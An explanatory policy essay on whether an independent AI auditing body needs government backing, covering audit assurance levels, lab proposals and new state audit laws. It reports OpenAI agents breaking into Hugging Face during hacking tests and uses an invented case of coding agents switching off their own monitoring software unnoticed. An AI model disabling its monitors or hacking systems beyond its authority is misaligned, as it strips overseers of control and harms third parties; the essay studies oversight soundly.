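# Does an independent AI auditing organisation need government backing, and what happens if the labs build one themselves?

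## What an AI auditing body does, and what government backing could mean

An AI auditing body is an organisation that helps check, from outside, whether the companies that train the most capable AI models run them safely and describe them truthfully. These companies are usually called labs, or "frontier developers" in policy papers. Finance and aviation have had similar bodies for decades. AI has a handful of research groups, a few government testing offices, and so many proposals that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, published a guide to them in September, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

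By early December 2026 the largest labs had promised to let outside auditors in, but it was not settled who would oversee those auditors. In September, six technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with internal and external auditors to assess safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*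 that the shape of the party's AI policy is still unclear and that the states may move faster. The line under the headline of Desai's (2026) opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?", is the right question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a stake in the answer.

The question became urgent in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is an AI model with tools and the freedom to pursue a task over many steps.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Three outsiders investigated, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in all. OpenAI decided how long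 they could stay. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. After the findings came out, one investigator admitted that there is a lack of good ways to oversee many AI agents working together, as they did in this attack. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", a figure no court has tested.

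### Evaluations, audits and certificates

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an assessor might set it 200 hacking problems and count the ones it solves. An audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Evaluations usually supply part of the evidence, and the rest comes from staff interviews, training logs, and notes from the meeting where someone approved a release.

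The difference matters because a sound evaluation can still give a false impression of a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A lab may submit its well-behaved flagship for testing while running a riskier model internally, or it may add a tool or relax a filter the week after the test. Components that pass separately may be dangerous when combined, and strong security on a public service doesn't show that the model is protected from theft on the training servers. The harm at Hugging Face came from agents under test rather than a product on sale, so an audit limited to released products would probably have missed it.

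Late changes have already undermined at least one outside check. OpenAI claimed to have fixed a weakness in the safeguards of GPT-5.5, a model it released in 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

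A standard is the written set of requirements that an auditor checks a company against. Without one, an auditor can do little more than check the lab's own promises, which the lab is free to make vague. Certification is a formal statement that a product or company meets a standard. Underwriters Laboratories certifies consumer goods, and manufacturers choose to pay for this because buyers look for its mark. Accreditation is formal approval of the auditor as competent and independent enough to do the work. If nobody has accredited the auditor, its certificates are only about as credible as its reputation.

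### Who does the checking now

METR is the best known private assessor. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of how well models act autonomously, most of them done in partnership with the developer, and its reviews of developers' own risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what its developers intend) to see what they miss. All three are taking part in a pilot that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November, as is Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. An embedded assessor works inside the lab, ideally with an employee's access.

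The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits but doesn't perform them. AP reports that it wants audits to be compulsory for every frontier developer. Miles Brundage of AVERI is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce. The paper is the most detailed account of the subject, but it is also partly an argument for more auditing, written by people who would do the auditing.

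The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and its British government counterpart, AISI, do similar testing before models are released. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Industry insiders doubt that CAISI has the expertise or the money to examine the newest systems properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Some of those insiders presumably work for companies that would rather build their own body, so there is reason for a little caution about their doubts.

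### Four jobs, and four places to stop a bad finding

An audit body can set standards, approve auditors, carry out audits and enforce the results. One organisation might do all four jobs, or they might be split among several. In financial auditing, private firms examine the books, while public authorities write the rules and punish breaches.

An invented case illustrates why the division matters. A lab claims that the AI agents that write its internal code cannot switch off the software monitoring them. An auditor finds that the agents switch it off in six of 200 runs, and that no alarm reaches a human.

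Whoever sets the standard could have prevented this finding before the audit began. If the standard applies only to publicly released models, the lab's internal agents are out of scope and nobody does the 200 runs. Labs with votes on a standards committee have an obvious motive to limit the scope this way, and legislators might do the same under enough lobbying. This is also the least visible way to block a finding, since it leaves no suppressed report for a journalist to find.

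A lab that picks its own assessor can choose a lenient one. In OpenAI's pilot, Mother Jones reports, the company in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. Giving the choice to government removes that problem but could let politics influence who is approved. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. An administration that shared the critics' view could refuse those evaluators a licence, however good their work.

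During an audit, the lab controls the auditor's access and can also limit what the auditor publishes. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo accepted for its work at OpenAI. Apollo could not publish what an engineer told it unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could say so. OpenAI could also ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable, and Apollo could explain how the redactions affected the report. These terms are fairly decent. METR (2026) had stricter ones for its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post before METR could publish it.

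If the finding survives all this and the auditor publishes it, the lab may repair the alarm, or it may dispute the method, promise a review and carry on. Under a voluntary scheme, nobody can force it to make the repair. An industry body could suspend the lab, if its board were willing to punish a company that funds it. A regulator could fine the lab or delay its next release, if the law gave it that power and the politicians overseeing it let it use it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Much of the current enthusiasm for embedded evaluators concerns access, but access doesn't make a lab act on a published finding.

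### Six degrees of government backing

Government can support any of the four jobs, and it can do so in at least six ways.

The lightest form of government backing is endorsement. Canada, France and four other countries have joined ten AI companies in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies agree to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce this. A government can go further and provide money or staff. Brundage and colleagues want governments to help fund research into the technology that deeper audits would need. A government can also give auditors legal protection. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would shield good-faith research and auditing from legal risk as long as the auditor follows established practice.

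The remaining degrees of government backing involve compulsion or direct control. A government can require companies to undergo audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would do that at federal level. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it. A government can also license the auditors, either directly or through a body it supervises. The usual model for this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Finally, a government can do the examining itself, as CAISI and AISI already do in part, although they mostly test models rather than audit whole companies.

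Each form of government backing can exist without the others. CAISI and AISI are government bodies, but they test models because the labs allow it, so the most direct form of government involvement currently places no duty on the companies. A law could also require every lab to have an audit but let it choose any auditor, in which case the lab would probably choose a lenient one. Strict licensing of auditors without a duty to be audited would produce excellent auditors, but no lab would have to employ them.

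"Government-backed" can therefore mean very different things. One supporter may have in mind a friendly statement from the White House, and another a licensing board with subpoena power. For any proposal, it helps to ask which of the four jobs the state would support, and how. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that a purely private system could decay into "compliance theater".

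### How much an audit can establish

Audits also differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust, and *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on that basis. "Black-box" access means sending the model questions and reading its answers. "Grey-box" access means seeing part of what is inside the model, and "white-box" access means seeing all of it.

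| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | Feasible, by the paper's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; safety documents; staff across several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
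| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs, and their dates for the two upper levels assumed that serious investment would begin soon after January 2026. There is some reason to expect slippage: the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

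The example of the lab with the broken alarm shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor would test the agents the lab supplied and could well discover that they can disable the monitor. But it would accept the lab's account of how it uses those agents, and it would learn nothing about a model the lab failed to mention. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the lab's own tests, check that the model under examination is the one in use, and ask for records of past incidents, which might reveal the broken alarm. It would still assume that its samples were representative and that nobody was actively deceiving it.

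At AAL-3 the auditor watches training runs and deployments as they happen and tracks the lab's computing power, so a large training run would be hard to hide. Only very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment, should get past it. AAL-4 is for an auditor who expects deception of that kind. Its methods borrow from arms control, and the paper suggests that it may one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

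The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies nearest the front. As an illustration, it suggests this group could be companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

Current audits are near the bottom of this scale. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Apollo's current work at OpenAI looks closer to AAL-2 in length and depth, with six people on site for four months and access to training data and unreleased models. It is doubtful that this work qualifies as AAL-2, however, because OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for security or intellectual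 property reasons.

The level also affects how much government support an audit body needs. A lab and an assessor can arrange an AAL-1 audit by contract. In the paper, AAL-2 auditors are already expected to be accredited, so someone has to accredit them. At AAL-3, someone other than the lab must pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. By AAL-4, the paper says government involvement is "likely necessary" for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. An audit body can therefore catch careless mistakes with little state support, but it probably needs more to catch a lab that lies.

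## The case for government backing

The argument for government backing starts from the risk that a lab will lie or change its mind. A lab's contract with an auditor lasts only as long as the lab wants it to, and it doesn't bind other labs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has welcomed voluntary agreements such as the White House accord. But InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company going back on its commitments is enough to endanger the public. thezvi quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic is nonetheless helping to plan SAFA, so Amodei presumably thinks a private body is worth having in the meantime.

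On this view, law can provide six things that a contract between companies can't: a duty that binds every developer, access that a company cannot withdraw, penalties as severe as blocking a release, money from a compulsory levy, legal protection for auditors who publish bad news, and classified information about threats. Hardly anyone asks for all six, and lab heads disagree about which they want.

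### What the labs are asking for

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body with federal oversight. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI version would decide which benchmark scores make a model "frontier" and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. AI labs would help write the first tests, but eventually the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

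At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the government would do little more than endorse the scheme. Once the tests had proved reliable, every model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States, which would be close to requiring a licence for each model.

Fortune (2026) lists the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box among the supporters of Hassabis's proposal. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the Treasury Secretary had helped to develop. Hassabis hoped to have the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SAFA would drop the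 federal overseer, the main difference between his proposal and ordinary self-regulation.

OpenAI wants compulsory rules but a weaker oversight body. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI, once it has the staff, should evaluate the most capable models before release, and that private assessors certified by CAISI should examine the labs periodically. CAISI would recommend fixes but could not block a model. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned. He argued that voluntary commitments are no longer enough now that AI is speeding up AI research. He also promised to help build industry standards "with or without government support", to complement a federal law rather than replace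 it.

Amodei goes furthest. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Every model above a threshold of computing power would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block any model that failed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his disagreement with Hassabis as being over whether government should be the only final referee.

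On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation, one of which covers testing and auditing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that government agencies, or third parties with government authorisation, would carry out compulsory tests and audits. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could stop its release under clear procedures, and could also stop the lab from training it or using it internally. The power over training and internal use is a significant addition to the June essay, which mentioned only deployment, because it would cover models still under test, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

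All three companies stand to gain from some of this. Hassabis says that being a designated Frontier Lab would carry "significant prestige", which is worth money. OpenAI's June blueprint would have federal law override state laws on the same risks, so the company would not have to comply with many different versions. When OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August, an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be part of its intention, which allows for other motives. Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq in November after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). It has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and a delay puts it at less of a disadvantage if rivals have to wait too.

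Self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and some of what Amodei asks for would hurt his own company. He wants states to remain free to go further than federal law, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have obeyed every rule. Still, self-interest is a good reason to read each plan closely. OpenAI's proposed evaluator, for example, could not stop OpenAI from releasing anything. Critics also say that rules of this kind favour large labs over small ones. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* tries to address this by covering only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

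### What law can do that a contract can't

A statute binds developers whether or not they agree to it, whereas a private body has to persuade them. Amodei describes one way to persuade them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This works best on companies that care what safety-minded researchers think of them.

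Commercial pressure discourages labs from staying in a voluntary scheme. Suppose four of five frontier labs hold each new model back for 30 days of tests, while the fifth releases its models straight away. The fifth lab gets a month's head start with every customer who wants the newest model, which gives the others a reason to leave the scheme. A private body could refuse the fifth lab a certificate, but it could not shut that lab out of the American market, which Hassabis's plan would eventually do.

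A legal duty does not guarantee candour, however. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real decisions, and suspects that a reluctant lab could game any compulsory risk report without much difficulty. A statute may also be hard to pass. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, too small to override a presidential veto. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House could respond coolly to a bill. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's own proposals have already met a cool response outside Anthropic.

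Law could also secure access. Nguyen and colleagues write that labs now grant it at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. The best private substitute is probably the multi-year agreement they suggest, which ties the lab's funding of evaluators to access, including access to models that the lab uses only internally. But if the lab breaks the agreement, the evaluator has to sue, and the model will probably be obsolete by the time a court rules. The evaluator may also be reluctant to sue a lab that could offer it another contract. Even labs with good intentions hold back. They have not given embedded evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, according to thezvi. An inspector with statutory powers could demand the records, and a lab that refused would have to explain why to a judge.

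Government-backed and private bodies differ most in the penalties they can impose. Anthropic proposes fines that scale with a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, alongside the power to block. A private body could write fines into its membership agreement, withdraw a certificate or expel a member. Expulsion is the heaviest of these penalties and also the most self-defeating. If the body expels a lab whose agents switch off their monitor, it can no longer observe those agents, and the lab keeps using them.

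A legal power is of little use, though, if the agency that holds it lacks the capacity to exercise it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up. Limited funding makes missed deadlines a real possibility. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the spending package Congress was negotiating that month allowed up to $10 million for CAISI. A bipartisan House draft in June would have authorised $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but Congress can authorise money without providing it.

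Supporters of the power to block know that it could also be abused. Amodei would confine it to his four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, wants government to have milder tools as well, so that it can push a company to fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent.

Secure funding is easier to reproduce without government. If the law imposed a levy on every frontier developer, no lab would pay its own auditor directly or be able to cut off the funding after a bad report. A private body has to rely on dues or donations. Dues give the biggest members leverage over the budget, because they can threaten to leave, and labs that don't join pay nothing. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued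 securities paid the agencies that rated them. An endowment that the labs couldn't take back would solve much of this without legislation, but someone would have to persuade the labs to fund it. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for his proposed body, but he doesn't say whether labs would have to pay.

The case for government backing is least developed on protection for auditors who publish bad news. Its supporters have written little about this, although much of their case depends on auditors being willing to antagonise powerful companies. Today auditors rely on negotiated clauses, like those in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Such a clause protects the auditor only within its terms. It is no defence against a lawsuit over what counts as confidential, and a small nonprofit could run out of money before it won. OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report serious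 risks from retaliation, but an outside auditor isn't an employee and would need separate protection. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose come closer to providing it.

Finally, government has information that it can't share with a private body. OpenAI says no company can replicate government's classified intelligence, its secure computing facilities, or its expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A private body could hire retired officials and read the open literature, but it could not find out what a hostile group had attempted last year, so it might test for the wrong thing. It also could not grant its own staff security clearances.

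Secrecy has drawbacks too. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that working too closely with the intelligence agencies could turn it into one of their subsidiaries. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who favours mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency, so that testing does not turn into licensing. That is a reasonable default, but it is hard to see how it could work for the most dangerous tests.

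### When the state should do the testing itself

Government can hold these powers and still leave most of the testing to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, to try to work out how to divide auditing between the two. The regimes cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, radio devices, large online platforms, company accounts, securities products, medical software, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at government contractors and on the power grid. All nine come from sectors that count as critical infrastructure and produce many patents.

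Stein and colleagues split every audit into three tasks: designing the audit, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body checks only the auditors.

To explain such differences, they propose three steps. The first is to judge how critical the audit is, which depends on how sensitive the information is, how expensive the company's claims are to verify, how uncertain the risk is, and how badly it could hurt outsiders. Across the nine regimes, public bodies did more where these factors were high. The second step is to ask who has, or could soon acquire, the staff, expertise and access to do the work efficiently. This matters more when criticality is low. The third is to give each task to whoever suits it: a public body, a private auditor that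 the public body appoints, or one that the company picks.

Applied to two audits of the same lab, the first step gives very different answers.

| What makes an audit critical | Can the model help someone make a biological weapon? | Did managers follow the lab's own procedure before a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | Extremely: the questions and the correct answers could both help an attacker | Somewhat: mainly trade secrets |
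| Cost of verifying claims | High: the tester needs the model without its filters, and specialists to grade the answers | Low: the auditor needs records and interviews |
| Uncertainty about the risk | High: good written advice may or may not make up for a lack of laboratory skill | Low: the lab has a written procedure |
| Harm to outsiders | Possibly a pandemic | Indirect |

For the biological test, then, a public body should take part in all three tasks, with the work divided according to who can do each part most efficiently. Government has biologists with security clearances, while private assessors probably have more practice at drawing hidden abilities out of a model. The public body should therefore write the dangerous questions and judge the answers, and supervise a private firm of its choosing that runs the model. An ordinary private auditor could check the release procedure, as long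 as a public body oversees the auditors.

This is roughly what Stein and colleagues recommend for AI in general. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to the model's internal workings. They would leave governance audits, security audits and black-box tests mostly to a private market under public oversight. The biological example suggests that not all black-box tests should be left to that market, because a tester can ask a model about pathogens without seeing its internal workings, and the answers are just as dangerous.

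There are also few frontier labs, so a public body may not need the private help it would need to audit many firms. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five, and argues that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. According to amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House work on the subject, wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough.

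The nine cases are limited evidence because Stein and colleagues looked at how the regimes divide the work and did not measure how well they perform. They assume that a regime works if its auditors suit its risks, yet state-backed auditing has sometimes failed in industries where the state was heavily involved. Cost is another reason for caution. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. Divided among 200 people, CAISI's $10 million comes to $50,000 each, with nothing left for computing time.

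### Giving the tests to public-interest institutions

Nguyen and colleagues think neither the labs nor the state should do the testing. Two of the three have first-hand experience of government testing: Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All three speak for themselves rather than for the Council. They accept a FINRA-style body in principle but would separate three of its functions and fund each separately.

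People who take no money from AI companies would define "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium, so that results from different evaluators could be compared. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. One suggested pairing is RAND, a research organisation with decades of classified work, and a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Together they would coordinate the evaluators who already work in government, universities and nonprofits.

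A small group of intelligence officials would help evaluators sharpen their tests on secret matters but would not write them. The body would report results in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of what a model can do. Nguyen and colleagues also want it to certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day. This should help with the late changes that have already undermined outside tests.

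The proposal responds well to the concern that evaluators will go easy on whoever pays them, and it might survive a hostile administration better than a government testing office would. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral funding would come from, and they concede that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. RAND's experience with secrets also doesn't give it any power over a lab. Its access would be guaranteed by an agreement with the companies, and a lab that broke it would face a lawsuit from a nonprofit. The same agreement would be much harder to abandon if it were backed by a statute.

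Nguyen and colleagues also disagree with Stein and colleagues over the biological test. Public officials would help write the questions under the logic drawn from aviation, but would only advise under Nguyen and colleagues' approach. The choice depends largely on whether a well-advised outsider can write as searching a test as someone who has read the intelligence. That is probably possible for most risks, but it seems doubtful for biological weapons, where a mistake would be very harmful.

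## Laws that already put public authority behind private auditors

Private organisations can check the labs while government sets the goals and decides who is qualified to check. This is a middle position between testing by the state and testing by the labs, and several American states have begun to put it into law. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest labs to hire an independent auditor every year, but it won't license the auditors. California will approve and register auditors, but it won't require labs to use them. Each state has enacted roughly half of the model, and Congress hasn't passed a bill that would combine mandatory audits with government approval of auditors.

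### Regulatory markets and verification organisations

The model draws heavily on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who calls it a "regulatory market" and worked out how it might apply to AI with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government first sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate for one type of accident, but doesn't prescribe how to achieve it. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods are likely to work. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which, so the regulators compete for clients and have a reason to look for cheaper and better methods. The government monitors the results and revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients keep missing the outcome.

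The threat of losing their licence keeps private regulators from competing by being lenient, but in frontier AI that threat may not be very convincing. With about five labs to oversee, there might be only two or three regulators. If the government closed one, at least one lab would have no oversight until another regulator took over. Regulators' performance is also hard to measure. A health department can count cases of food poisoning to see which inspectors are doing badly, but a government would not want to wait for a pandemic to learn the same about an AI regulator. For the worst risks, it would have to use a proxy, such as how well a model's safeguards resist a team of expert attackers, and regulators and labs could learn to satisfy the proxy without reducing the risk.

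Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a similar scheme. Government again sets the outcomes and licenses competing private assessors, which Fathom calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), but developers choose whether to take part. Those that do get a mark that customers trust and some legal certainty. Participation would be compulsory for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that improves itself, because Fathom thinks the stakes there are too high to make it optional. Fathom admits that a competitive market suits the voluntary part of the scheme better than the compulsory part. People's worries about frontier labs are mostly about these four risks, so there may be little competition between IVOs for the checks that matter most.

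Fathom wants IVOs to test the models with their own tools, not just confirm that a company follows its own procedures. Suppose the government required that a model not help a novice make a pathogen any more than a search engine would. One IVO might ask biologists to grade the model's answers. Another might set students a harmless laboratory task, with and without the model's help. The government would accept either method if it worked, and would withdraw the licence of an IVO that kept passing models that later proved to give real help.

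Fathom's claim that legislators and labs are converging on its model should be discounted a little, because the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's IVO bill. But some laws do support the claim. In May, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts check products against them. Virginia is still studying the idea. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a legislative commission will recommend how the state could license IVOs, and that a bill could follow in early 2027.

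### The main laws side by side

In the table, "large developer" means a company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. SB and AB stand for Senate Bill and Assembly Bill.

| Law | Whom it covers | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see, and what becomes public | Penalty | Start |
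|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | The developer | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules; the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million for a first violation, such as having no audit; up to $3 million for each later one | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that apply to become IVOs | The developer, if it wants an audit | Left to the contract; the IVO reports yearly to the state on its methods and funding | Suspension or loss of IVO status | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
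| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state AI law | The client | Left to the contract; the report goes to the client and must disclose gaps in access | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large developers | No audit required | The developer publishes its own safety framework | None for having no audit | January 2026 |
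| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large developers | No audit required | The developer publishes its own transparency reports | None for having no audit | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it and whose models pose systemic risk | The developer appoints an outside evaluator | Evaluators test the model itself | Under the EU's AI Act: demands for information or access, or a recall | Rules from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

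### Illinois and the duty to be audited

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Trump administration strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers.

Under the Act, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Each year an independent auditor must check whether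 the developer has substantially complied and assess its internal controls for ensuring compliance.

The obvious objection to the scheme is that the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting frontier safety experts. But no state office has to approve the auditor beforehand, so its competence might only be questioned after a weak audit.

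Auditors in Illinois would have better access than Apollo has at OpenAI. A lab worried about security or trade secrets could make the auditor read a document on its premises, without taking notes or making copies, but the auditor would still be entitled to see any document the audit reasonably required.

The publication rules are weaker. The lab has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The lab makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the lab may still redact it on the same grounds, so the attorney general may never read the most important passage. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records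 requests, so its drafters presumably expected the state to obtain some.

Illinois requires a lab's framework to address internal use, including models that get around oversight. The invented lab whose coding agents switch off their monitor in six of 200 runs therefore could not leave those agents out altogether, which would otherwise be one of the easiest ways to block a bad finding. The lab would also have to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

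However, the Act mostly lists the subjects a framework must address and lets the lab decide what to promise. If the lab had promised to test its monitor every month and hadn't done so, the auditor would report a deviation, and the attorney general could sue. If it had promised only to "monitor internal agents appropriately", an auditor might find that it had substantially complied even though the monitor was broken. The Act also doesn't expressly require the auditor to do the 200 runs. Some outside testing is likely, because a framework must describe how the lab uses third parties to assess risks, but the annual audit is closer to the check on a company's procedures that Fathom considers insufficient.

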